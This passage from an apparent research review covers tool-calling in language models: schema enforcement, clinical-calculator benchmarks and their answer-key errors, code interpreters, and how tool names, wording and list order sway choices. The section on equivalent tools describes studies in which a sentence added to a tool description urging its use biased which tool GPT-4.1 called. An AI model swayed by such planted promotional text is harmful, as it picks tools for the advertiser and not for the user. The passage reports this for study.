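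Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to low feasible mass, meaning that the model gives little probability to the outputs the schema allows. The model would normally begin with a sentence, but the software makes it begin with a brace, so it has to continue from an opening it would rarely write. In their example, the model under enforcement solves 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answers 27, although the solution is 14. But dividing 81 by 3, the first step of the solution, gives 27. The schema in this example has only one slot, so the model may simply have had no room for the second step.

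The proposed remedy, draft-conditioned decoding, addresses both causes. The model first writes a draft without the schema, such as its reasoning or a plan. The software then adds the draft to the prompt and enforces the schema on a second, final output. The draft leads the model to give the schema's tokens a higher probability, and the model has already reasoned through the task before the schema applies.

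Averaged over the six models and four sets of problems, the share of outputs that were both valid and correct rose from 32.9% with plain enforcement to 43.5%. On school word problems, the share rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for the 1B model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for the 14B model. The method improved results for every combination of model and problem set, but it requires generating two texts.

Gains from the draft were smallest where the format itself is difficult. One problem set, FOLIO, requires the model to translate statements into formal logic that a theorem prover checks. When the prompt merely described the format, the models gave a correct and valid answer between 0% and 1% of the time. Enforcement raised this to between 15% and 23%, so it can help considerably with an unfamiliar notation. The draft then added between 1 and 12 points, and no model passed 32%.

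Ray found a similar pattern in a smaller test with four models. Asking for JSON in the prompt gave 24.5% usable, correct answers, and a schema with only an answer field gave 26.8%. Adding a field for a short explanation raised this to 36.5%, and solving the problem first and formatting the answer afterwards gave 40.7%.

Chavan suggests that drafting could restore the missing email call, because a free draft would include both calls. But Qwen3-0.6B also left out the email when its output was unconstrained, so its draft might omit it too. A plan in prose might include the email, but Chavan did not test one.

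Some commercial systems already let the model reason freely before they enforce a schema. In Anthropic's mode for JSON responses, for example, the grammar constrains only the final output. Enforcement may therefore do less harm to models that reason at length before calling a tool than to the small models in these experiments.

### Large models and schemas too complex to enforce

Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, tested six large commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models extracted data from 35 PDF documents under five schemas with between 12 and 369 fields each. Each model first got the schema in its prompt, and then worked in its provider's enforced mode.

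Enforcement is meant to guarantee valid outputs, but it lowered their share from 51% (107 of 210) to 37% (77 of 210), mainly because providers can refuse a schema before the model writes anything. All three providers refused the résumé schema, which had 31 fields. Models had produced valid output for it in 26 of 42 attempts with the prompt alone, but produced none with enforcement. Across the other four schemas, enforcement reduced the total number of valid outputs by only four. With or without enforcement, no model produced valid output for the financial report schema, which had 369 fields.

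Where the providers accepted the schema, enforcing it made the extracted content more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. GPT-5's share of correct fields on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following a grammar over thousands of tokens may compete with attention to the document. But the drop amounts to 22 fields, and GPT-5 had been getting about 11 right per document, so two documents without usable output would be enough to explain it. On research papers, enforcement raised GPT-5's share from 0% to 32.3% and GPT-5.2's from 6.2% to 51.0%.

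These refusals may be partly out of date. An update of February 4, 2026 to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced support for more complex schemas. But Anthropic currently limits each request to 20 strict tools and 24 optional parameters, and advises developers with many tools to use strict mode only for the critical ones. It also recommends making optional parameters required, because each optional one roughly doubles part of the grammar. This makes the schema easier to enforce but increases the pressure on the model to make up missing values.

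Refusing a schema is a safe failure because the developer sees an error and no call runs. *ExtractBench* does not show how large models behave when calls do run, since its models only fill in one form per document and never choose a tool or change an account. The other three experiments involve calls or short answers, but their largest model has 14 billion parameters. None of the four compares strict mode on and off for a large model that serves customers through real tools.

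## Experiments that hand the calculation to a tool

Schema enforcement controls the form of an answer but leaves the model to work out its content. In other experiments, the model reads the problem and a program calculates the result. Many use clinical calculators, the formulas and point scores doctors use to turn a patient's measurements into a dose or a risk.

One simple calculator estimates LDL cholesterol as total cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol minus a fifth of the triglycerides. To use it on a patient's note, a model needs the formula, the patient's three values and correct arithmetic. Researchers can supply or withhold each of these separately. In an example from *MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 had the right formula and values, 215 − 10 − 385/5, but answered 142 instead of 128.

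A tool that only calculates would have prevented this error. The idea goes back to program-aided prompting, which Gao, Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes its solution as a short program, and an interpreter runs it to compute the answer. The model still chooses the formula and the numbers.

### MedCalc-Bench and the earliest error

MedCalc-Bench has 1,047 questions about 55 calculators that are popular on the medical website MDCalc. Each question comes with a patient note averaging about 530 words. For most calculators based on an equation, an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer, while point scores and dates must match exactly. GPT-4, the best of the eight models, got 37.9% right when it reasoned step by step and 50.9% when it also saw a worked example for the same calculator.

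Khandekar and colleagues divided the wrong answers into three main kinds. In a knowledge error the model uses a wrong formula or scoring rule, in an extraction error it takes a wrong value from the note, and in a computation error it gets the arithmetic wrong. They counted only the earliest error in each answer. They used GPT-4 to classify the answers, and its labels were right in 89% of the 200 cases checked by hand. The table gives each kind of error as a share of all questions.

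| Earliest error | GPT-4, no example | GPT-4, worked example | Llama 3 8B, no example | Llama 3 8B, worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 35% | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Extraction | 19% | 13% | 11% | 17% |
| Computation | 8% | 16% | 13% | 29% |
| All errors | 62% | 49% | 84% | 73% |

A worked example shows the model the formula but does little to improve its arithmetic, yet the share of all questions counted as computation errors at least doubled for both models when one was added. The earliest-error rule can explain much of the increase, because once the example corrects the formula, any arithmetic error that follows is counted instead. The 8% in the first column therefore probably understates how many of GPT-4's answers contained faulty arithmetic.

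### Errors in the answer key

Some of the failures came from errors in the benchmark's reference answers. To produce these answers, GPT-4 extracted values from the notes, medical professionals checked them, and Python scripts put them into the formulas. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimated that at least 27% of the answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the note.

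To recompute the benchmark's original answers, the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, five times on each question with web search and code, and kept an answer if at least four runs agreed. Physicians then worked through 50 of the questions on which the old and new answers differed most. They agreed with the new answer in 74% of cases and with the original in 20%. These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, since the 50 questions were among the most disputed. Using the original answers understated recent models' scores by 16 to 23 percentage points.

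*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found more than 20 errors in the scripts. One script, which scores a patient's other illnesses, looked for liver disease under the misspelled name `liver_diease`, so patients with liver disease got no points for it.

Krohn-Grimberghe also tested how much of the difficulty came from remembering formulas. Adding the calculator's specification to the prompt raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. The model could run Python in both conditions but was not told to. Most of the errors that were left were in extraction and arithmetic. A stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V got wrong with the best prompt. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of the remaining 58 failures to the answer key or the scoring and 29 to the model, and left 10 undecided.

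The two newest experiments below use a corrected version, MedCalc-Bench Verified, which has 1,100 test questions, 20 for each calculator.

### Ready-made calculators and free code

A tool can contain the formula or leave it to the model. *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell, Chu and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of tool on 48 tasks over 10,000 trials. Some models could retrieve reference text, some had a code interpreter, and some could call OpenMedCalc, a set of ready-made calculators. OpenMedCalc helped most, reducing wrong answers from 88% to 16% for LLaMa-based models and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based models.

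An interpreter does arithmetic as exactly as a ready-made calculator, so the calculator's advantage is probably that it already contains the formula, which a model with an interpreter has to remember. With the same calculators, the LLaMa-based models were still wrong more than three times as often as the GPT-based ones, so at least that difference is due to the models. The team's post, *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, reports that accuracy rose from 33% to over 95%, which fits only the GPT-based models.

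In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) added the formula and the code separately. They removed 108 faulty items from the original benchmark and tested Llama 3.1 8B on the other 940. A language model then labeled every kind of error it found in each answer, so an answer could have several labels.

| Errors found | Neither | Code only | Formula only | Formula and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
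| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Value missing | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |

Code alone cut arithmetic errors by 335, but wrong values rose by 115 and missing values by 122. The earliest-error rule cannot explain this rise, because an answer could have more than one label. Errors seem to have moved from the arithmetic into the arguments. When the model also had the formula, code removed 244 arithmetic errors and the other counts changed little, with wrong values rising by 24 and missing values falling by 11.

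One possible reason is that a program must name every variable and give it a value. A model that only half remembers a formula can be vague about its inputs in prose, but has to specify them in code. If so, the code revealed some confusion that was already there.

The judge may also have treated code and prose differently. Wang, Xia and colleagues report that one model they tried as a judge struggled to assess Python. In a check against medical experts, the judge's agreement with them was 74% for arithmetic errors and 75% for wrong values, compared with 96% and 76% for human non-experts. The fall in arithmetic errors is large enough to hold up despite the judge's mistakes, but the rise in wrong values is less certain.

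### Supplying the formula and the values separately

Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) compared these conditions more systematically in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*. They ran two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on all 1,100 questions five times in each condition.

| Condition | Formula | Patient's values | Who calculates | 7B | 32B |
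|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note only | from memory | model extracts | model | 19.6% | 28.7% |
| Values given | from memory | given | model | 29.2% | 49.8% |
| Both given, model calculates | given | given | model | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Both given, program calculates | given | given | model's program | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Neither given, program calculates | from memory | model extracts | model's program | 28.0% | 44.7% |

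In the first two conditions the models saw only the first 120 or 250 words of the note, which lowers those scores somewhat. The third and fourth conditions use the same formula, values and full note, and differ only in how the model gets its answer. Writing a program raised the score by 7.1 points at 32B (95% interval 0.5 to 14.6) and by 3.3 points at 7B (−3.5 to 10.4), so the gain at 7B may be zero. The intervals are wide because questions about the same calculator tend to succeed or fail together.

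Accuracy doesn't separate wrong answers from missing ones, a difference that matters for a tool-only system. The 7B model gave a wrong answer 28.0% of the time when it did its own arithmetic and 18.0% of the time when it used a program. With a program, it produced no valid answer in another 6.7% of cases, usually because the program crashed or the restricted interpreter rejected it, so some silent errors became visible. For the 32B model, using a program reduced wrong answers from 16.5% to 8.8%, and only 0.7% of cases had no valid answer.

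Programs can also lower a model's score if it is bad at writing them. Mistral-7B scored 39.1% with its own arithmetic but 31.4% with programs, because nearly a third of its attempts with programs produced no valid answer. Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, gained about 4 percentage points from programs.

Withholding both the formula and the values lowered the accuracy of programs by 47 points at 7B and 46 at 32B. This comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from forgetting a formula and how much from misreading a note. A second comparison helps separate the two by using a library of 22 hand-written calculators that covers 440 of the questions. The library got all 440 right when the researchers supplied the correct values. When the models extracted the values themselves, it got 97.1% right with the 7B model and 97.5% with the 32B model.

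So giving the calculation to code can remove many more errors than extracting the inputs introduces. On those 440 questions, the models were wrong 16.4% and 8.6% of the time when they did their own arithmetic, even with the formula and all the values in the prompt. With the library, they also had to find the values in the note, but they gave a wrong answer only 1.4% and 0.5% of the time and no answer about 2% of the time.

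Programs written without the formula or the values scored only 39.6% and 57.5% on the same questions. Both systems read the whole note and left the arithmetic to code, but the library contained the formula and its prompt listed the values to look for. So the models' main weakness on these questions was not knowing the formula or which values it needed.

The 97% figure applies to the easier part of the benchmark. All 22 calculators in the library use laboratory results, physical measurements or dates, which a note usually states outright. None is a point score that requires a judgment about symptoms. The library gives no answer to the other 660 questions, so it covers only 40% of the whole set. The 32B model reached 91.1% using the library with the correct values where it applies and programs elsewhere.

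One annotator also read a sample of 60 wrong answers from each model's programs in the condition where the prompt contained both the formula and the values. The program used a wrong value or unit in 46 of the 7B model's cases and 32 of the 32B model's, typically because the model had added an unnecessary unit conversion. It took a wrong branch in another 9 of the 7B model's cases and 24 of the 32B model's, for instance by choosing the neighboring band in a scoring table. A model may therefore change a value even when the prompt gives it correctly. Code that inserted the known values directly, as OpenAI recommends for order numbers, would prevent this.

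### Correct code for an outdated formula

A program can correctly apply a formula that is out of date. In a preliminary review of the 55 calculators, Ocampo Osorio and colleagues had some concern about 16. Clinical guidelines have replaced four of them, including a kidney function formula that multiplies the estimate for Black patients by 1.212, which turns 50 into 60.6. In 2021 a US task force recommended a version without race, but the benchmark still counts the old result as correct because its reference answers are the calculators' output.

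In other cases, experts disagree about which formula to use. Two published formulas correct a patient's sodium level for high blood sugar. One adds 1.6 mEq/L for every 100 mg/dL of glucose above 100, and the other adds 2.4. At a glucose level of 600 mg/dL, the corrections are 8 and 12 mEq/L. A tool will apply either formula exactly, and both results will pass schema validation.

Auditors have also used different versions of the same calculator. For the liver score MELD, Krohn-Grimberghe updated the script to the version that has governed US transplant allocation since 2023. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues scored answers against the older version, so the same program could be marked right in one study and wrong in the other.

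The four replaced calculators also account for much of the benefit of writing programs. On those questions, the 32B model scored 90.0% with programs and 36.5% with its own arithmetic. Without those questions, the overall advantage of programs falls from 7.1 points to 3.4, with an interval of −2.1 to 9.8 that includes zero. Three of the four calculators use logarithms or powers, which language models often get slightly wrong. Code helps most with this kind of arithmetic, and a 32B model can do much of the rest almost as well without it.

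### When a model writes the calculator

Writing calculators by hand takes time, so some researchers have a model write them. *AgentMD* (2025) describes a system that produced 2,164 calculators from medical papers. Over 85% passed quality checks and over 90% passed unit tests, which run the code on small examples with known results. Hundreds could still have failed.

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, sorted the errors of such a system by their source. It works in three steps:

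1. For each calculator, a large model, GPT-5.5, finds the rule on medical websites and writes a Python function. The system tests the function on eight randomly chosen examples, and GPT-5.5 can revise it up to four times.
2. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, reads each patient note and fills in a schema with the values that the calculator needs.
3. The function computes the answer.

The system got 86.73% of the 1,100 questions right, compared with 69.46% when the same small model answered directly. This 17-point gain comes partly from more accurate arithmetic and partly from the formulas in the functions, which the small model would otherwise have to remember. The gain depended heavily on the quality of those formulas. When GPT-5.5 wrote the functions without looking up the rules or testing the code, the system scored 73.27%, less than 4 points above the small model alone.

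Of the 146 wrong answers that remained, Zhong and colleagues attribute 80 to extraction, because at least one value taken from the note was wrong, and 66 to the generated tools, because all the extracted values matched the reference. The figure of 66 is probably a little too high, since the tools gave only 56 wrong answers when they received the benchmark's own correct values. A deterministic tool always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so in at least ten of the 66 cases the extracted values must have differed from the correct ones in a way the matching missed, perhaps in a unit or a date format.

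One extraction error concerns the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in patients with chest pain. The patient is a 47-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure who takes atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug.

| Part of the score | Finding | Points with the model's values | Points in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | slightly suspicious | 0 | 0 |
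| Heart tracing | normal | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 47 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk factors | 2 or 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Troponin, a marker of heart damage | over 3 times the limit | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **5** |

The model counted diabetes and high blood pressure and set high cholesterol to false. The reference answer also counts high cholesterol, based on the atorvastatin prescription, and this third risk factor earns the extra point. The function added up the points correctly in both cases. By the test used for the shop, this is an error of input framing, since the call would be right if the patient's cholesterol were normal. The reference answer is also questionable, because doctors prescribe atorvastatin to many people with diabetes whose cholesterol is not high, so the prescription doesn't prove the diagnosis.

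In a second case, the extracted values were right but the tool was wrong. The question was how much dexamethasone is equivalent to 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone, another steroid. The function checked whether the drug's name contained "cortisone" before checking for "hydrocortisone", so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker drug, and returned 162.935 × 0.75/25 = 4.89 mg. Using the standard figure for hydrocortisone, 20 instead of 25, gives 6.11 mg. The reference answer is 6.029 mg, which matches the result of first rounding 0.75/20 down to 0.037. Krohn-Grimberghe lists intermediate rounding in the steroid calculator among the benchmark's errors, but here the difference is within the 5% tolerance.

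This bug will understate every hydrocortisone dose by a fifth until somebody finds it. Eight random test examples may easily miss it. If one steroid question in eight involved hydrocortisone, the chance that none of the eight examples did would be (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the examples do not guarantee coverage of every branch in the code. The bug counts as a moved error, although the tool removed many more errors.

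### From wrong fields to wrong answers

The small model filled in 97.47% of the required fields correctly. The 55 calculators need 328 fields in total, about six each. If errors were independent, the chance that a note has at least one wrong field would be 1 − 0.9747⁶, or about 14%. But only 80 of the 1,100 questions, or 7.3%, failed because of extraction.

The number of fields helps explain the gap. With 20 questions per calculator, the model filled in 20 × 328 = 6,560 fields, of which about 166 were wrong. Only 80 answers were wrong, which could have happened in two ways. The errors may have clustered, with about two wrong fields in each failed note. Or every wrong field may have been in a different note, in which case 86 notes had a wrong field but still a right answer.

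Both effects are likely. Extraction errors were most common in calculators that require clinical judgment, such as the HEART score, so they probably clustered in the harder notes. Some wrong fields don't change the result. If the man with chest pain had also smoked, he would have had four risk factors, and missing one would still have left three and the correct score of 5. The 5% tolerance for equations also allows small errors.

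Zhong and colleagues found the reverse in another model, GLM-4, which matched a high share of fields without a corresponding gain in final answers. One wrong field can make the final answer wrong even when all the others are right, so field accuracy alone doesn't reliably predict how often a system will fail.

### Mathematics with a code interpreter

A competition mathematics problem leaves a model much more to decide than a clinical calculator does, since the calculator's formula settles the answer once the values are entered. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with and without a Python interpreter, on 1,000 competition problems for which code is useful but not enough. The interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. The largest gain was for o4-mini, which went from 45.1% to 64.4%.

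GPT-5 then checked solutions with correct final answers for four kinds of error. With the interpreter, algebra and arithmetic errors became less common. Logic errors, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies became more common in nearly all the models, and fewer solutions were free of errors.

Typically, the model had a program check many cases and treated the result as a proof. Suppose a problem asks whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward. A program that tries 0 to 30 finds only primes. The formula fails at n = 40, where it gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. The program is right about the 31 numbers it checks, but the model makes an error of input framing by giving the program a narrower question than the one in the problem.

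There is a good case that errors moved here, because the figures compare each model with itself and measure changes in how often each error occurs, not its share of all errors. But the comparison covers only solutions with a correct final answer, and the interpreter adds to those. With it, o4-mini solved 193 more problems overall, and it may have solved some of them by searching for an answer that it could not derive. Without the interpreter it would have got these wrong, and GPT-5 would not have judged them. Unless the judged solutions cover the same problems in both conditions, logic errors can become more common even if the tool has not made any solution worse.

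The finding that reasoning got worse as the number of tool calls rose has a similar problem. Harder tasks probably need more calls and also produce weaker reasoning, so the calls may not be the cause.

The results also depend on GPT-5's judgment, and a language model may favor a written derivation over a program's output regardless of quality. When GPT-5 compared each model's two solutions, it chose the one written without the interpreter 52.4% of the time on average, a small margin. But for Claude Opus 4, it chose the solution written with the interpreter 58.6% of the time.

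Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read ten solutions per model that their automated measures had marked as most suspect, and found that code had replaced necessary reasoning in 54.3% of them. Almost half of even these cases were false alarms. The percentage applies only to these suspect solutions, so it does not show how common the problem is in ordinary ones.

How much these errors matter depends on what the system is for. If only the final answer counts, a correct answer found by search does no harm, though searching would fail on the formula above. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to derive the solution itself and treat code results only as hints. GPT-5 picked the new solutions over the ordinary ones with the interpreter 52.7% of the time, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it had scored without the tool.

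## Experiments that change the wording and keep the task

Researchers test for presentation effects, such as the one a renamed refund reason could cause in the shop, by giving a model the same task several times and changing one piece of text. If nothing else differs and the model's calls change by more than chance would explain, the new text caused the change. But researchers usually write the alterations themselves, so these experiments do not show how often real tools contain such wording.

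### Fifteen changes to what the model reads

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied how models fill in parameters. They first went through the logs of ToolLLaMA, an open tool-calling model, and sorted its faulty arguments into five kinds:

- **Missing information:** the model leaves out a parameter that the task needs.
- **Redundant information:** the model sets a parameter the user never mentioned, such as a limit on the number of results.
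- **Hallucinated name:** the model invents a parameter that the tool does not have.
- **Task deviation:** the value does not fit the request, such as the region "US" in a question about Australia.
- **Specification mismatch:** the value has the wrong type, range or format, such as "Australia" where the tool expects an abbreviation.

Hallucinated names are structural errors, and task deviations are semantic errors. Missing information and specification mismatches can be either, depending on what the schema declares.

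The team then made 15 changes to the three sources from which a model takes its arguments:

- **Tool documents (6 changes):** removing the descriptions of required parameters, removing usage examples, substituting another tool's descriptions, stating wrong data types, swapping two parameters' descriptions, and reordering the descriptions.
- **The user's request (4):** removing the first value, removing the last value, replacing values with complicated phrases, and adding similar but irrelevant details.
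- **Tool results (5):** replacing key names with meaningless labels, adding a prefix to identifiers, rewriting keys in camel case, rewriting them with underscores, and breaking the JSON format.

The team collected 600 runs for each of four models and applied every change to each run, which made 9,000 altered runs per model. An altered run failed if its arguments differed from those of the original, correct run in any of the five ways. The table shows the changes that mattered most and the underscore change, which keeps the text's meaning.

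| Failure | Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-Plus | ToolLLaMA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task deviation | Underscores in result keys | 18.8% | 19.3% | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Task deviation | First value removed from request | 58.2% | 51.3% | 41.7% | 55.2% |
| Task deviation | Wrong data types in document | 46.0% | 49.0% | 14.2% | 37.8% |
| Specification mismatch | Underscores in result keys | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
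| Specification mismatch | Wrong data types in document | 23.2% | 24.0% | 20.5% | 21.5% |
| Missing information | Underscores in result keys | 7.2% | 5.2% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Missing information | Required descriptions removed | 9.7% | 15.3% | 5.3% | 22.2% |
| Hallucinated name | Highest rate under any change | 1.3% | 0.2% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

The results include no rates for unaltered runs, so the underscore rows are the closest thing to a control. Both GPT models deviated from the task in about 19% of the underscore runs and in 13% to 21% of runs under most of the other changes. They would probably have deviated about as often if the team had rerun the tasks unchanged. Removing a value from the request raised task deviations by 32 to 54 percentage points over the underscore rows, far too much to be run-to-run variation.

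Removing a value from a request raised the rate of missing information by at most 5 points, so the models mostly filled in a value anyway. Only 4% to 11% of the resulting wrong values closely resembled the originals. Some removals did no harm because the model could work out the value from the rest of the request, as when "Japanese language (ja)" lost the "ja", or sometimes found it by calling another tool.

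Hallucinated names remained rare under all 15 changes. Xiong and colleagues conclude that these errors come mainly from the model, while the other failures come mainly from the inputs. The claim about the other failures has good support, but the claim about hallucinated names is weaker because none of the changes altered the names of the tools or parameters, the part of the input most likely to cause a naming error.

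### Renaming tools to suit the model

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, did change the names. Small models often call a plausible tool that is not on the list, and the team's explanation is that they fall back on names that were common in their training text. Their method, PA-Tool, gives each tool and parameter a new name in three steps:

1. The model reads a description of the tool or parameter and proposes 32 names.
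2. For each proposal, software counts how many of the others it could turn into with a few character edits. The limit is a fifth of the length of the longest proposal. This count is the name's peakedness.
3. The software chooses the name with the highest count, on the assumption that the model produces many variants of a name it knows well.

Suppose the model proposes `refund_order`, `refund_orders`, `refund_an_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_money` for the shop's refund tool. The longest name has 15 characters, so the limit is three edits. `refund_order` is one edit from the second name and three from the third, so its count is 2. The second and third names are four edits apart, so each has a count of 1, and the last two names have 0. The tool's name becomes `refund_order`, and a lookup table translates the model's calls back to `issue_refund`, so the code doesn't change.

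On MetaTool, a test of tool choice with 199 tools, Llama 3.1 8B's calls to tools that do not exist fell by 80.0%, its confusions between tools with similar functions fell by 24.0%, and its choices of unrelated tools fell by 18.8%. On another benchmark, RoTBench, the same model's accuracy at choosing tools rose from 58.1% to 68.6%. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, improved from 43.6% to 60.6% at recognizing that no listed tool was suitable. But Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 75.1% to 72.6% on tasks that need several tools.

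The gains were smaller in complete tasks. In the simulated shop conversations of τ-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B finished 11.1% of tasks with the new names, up from 9.7% with the old ones, and its calls to nonexistent tools fell only from 115 to 98. Larger models generally gained less, although GPT-4.1 mini improved by 12.1 points on tasks that need several tools.

A naming error therefore depends on both the model's habits and the names in the schema, so a developer can either constrain the model's output or change the names. Schema enforcement, which blocks names that are not on the list, raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool selection accuracy on RoTBench from 49.5% to 78.1%, while renaming raised it only to 55.2%. But enforcement does not stop the model from choosing the wrong listed tool, and its results on MetaTool were mixed. Using both methods together improved most results.

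### Key names that act as instructions

Under schema enforcement, a field's name becomes part of the text the model continues when it writes the field's value, so the name may work as an instruction. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested this on math problems with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The output always had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Le named the reasoning field either `steps` or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

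On school word problems, using the long name in the enforced schema improved five models and harmed two. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama 3.2 3B fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. The prompt still called the field `steps`, so the software made the model write a name that the prompt had not mentioned. This may explain the fall, because Llama 3.2 3B reached 68.5% when the long name appeared in both the prompt and the schema.

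The effect of the enforced name was hard to predict. On a harder set of 500 problems, only two models showed a clear effect, and both got worse. When Le repeated the school problems with random sampling instead of always taking the most probable token, the effect on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 changed from a gain of 6.4 points to a loss of 13.4. Developers therefore have to test key names with the model and settings they use rather than rely on a general rule. Le did not test tool calls, where a value often only needs copying from the request and the key may matter less.

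### Choosing between equivalent tools

When a model has several tools for the same job, small differences in the list can determine which one it calls. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two copies of the same tool. GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76.7% and 0%.

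The team then added a sentence to one copy's description that called it the most effective function and urged the model to use it whenever possible. They tested each pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, and a combination of edits raised the ratio of edited to original to more than 11 to 1. The added sentence changed which copy GPT-4.1 chose but hardly changed how often it used at least one copy correctly, which was 78.9% with the sentence and 81.0% with identical copies.

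A biased choice does harm when the tools differ in what they can do. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models favored the first of two identical listings by 72 points. When the experiment praised a tool whose limit was too small for the request, one of the models had a 71-point preference for whichever tool came second, so list order largely decided whether it chose the tool that could do the job.

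Tool order matters much less when one tool is clearly right, so it seems to act mainly as a tiebreaker. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that, with lists of 15 tools, instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters were nearly 100% accurate wherever the right tool appeared.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured these preferences in seven models. They grouped tools from a public marketplace into ten sets of five, wrote 100 requests that every tool in a set could answer, and rotated the order of the list. They define bias as the distance between the model's choices and an even split:

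δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here Pᵢ is the share of calls that go to option i, and K is the number of options. If the first of five positions gets 70% of the calls and the others get 7.5% each, δ is 0.5. When the options are positions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.504 and Qwen3 235B scored 0.168. When they are the tools themselves, all seven models scored between 0.249 and 0.370.

In the proposed remedy, a smaller model lists the tools that can answer the request, and code picks one of them at random. The smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable tool (its precision was 99.6%), but it missed 11% of the suitable ones. A shop with only one refund tool doesn't need this remedy.

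### How parameter names affect the choice of tool

In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five current models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. In a collection of 367,174 tools for the Model Context Protocol, they found 169 named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters among them. They then offered the models tools that differed only in the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters.

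They estimated the effect of each difference with a conditional logit model, which gives the probability that the model picks the tool in position i:

P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

The value of x is 1 for tools with one version of the text and 0 for tools with the other. β measures the effect of the text, and γ measures the effect of position. Among the effects distinguishable from zero, the median size was 3.82 for parameters and 1.48 for server names. If position is left out, a model choosing between two tools would pick the favored version about 98% and 81% of the time, respectively.

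In one comparison, two email tools differed only in whether the recipient field was named `to` or `recipient_id`. The models chose the `recipient_id` tool only 1% to 10% of the time. They chose a tool whose field was named `receiver`, a word that never appeared in the requests, 35% to 51% of the time. The models seem to have read `recipient_id` as requiring an identifier, which the request did not supply. That inference was reasonable but wrong here. The models could also use a schema correctly. When a request asked to copy in another person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it came second.

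Blankenstein and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with tool descriptions mattering most and parameters least. But they scrambled only the parameters' descriptions, while Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure.

Wording also affects whether a model calls a tool. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports tests of five wordings on questions about molecules. Four of the models called the tool noticeably more often with some wordings than with others. Where the wording changed a model's decision to call the tool, it also changed whether the answer was right for 58% to 63% of questions, compared with 0.5% to 28% where the decision stayed the same.

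### Tools that change after release

Developers rename parameters, rewrite descriptions and add tools after a system is in use. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) simulated these changes for Qwen3.5-9B on 300 dialogues that each originally came with one tool.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Dialogues lost |
|---|---|---|---|
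| One similar tool added | 75.7% | 71.0% | 14 |
| Descriptions reworded | 76.0% | 74.7% | 4 |
| Parameters renamed or reordered | 76.7% | 76.0% | 2 |

Accuracy with the original tools varied by three dialogues between runs, so the last two changes may have had no effect. This is compatible with the strong effect of parameter names that Li and colleagues found. Renaming a parameter can lead a model to choose the other tool when two are available, but these dialogues had only one tool unless the researchers added a second.

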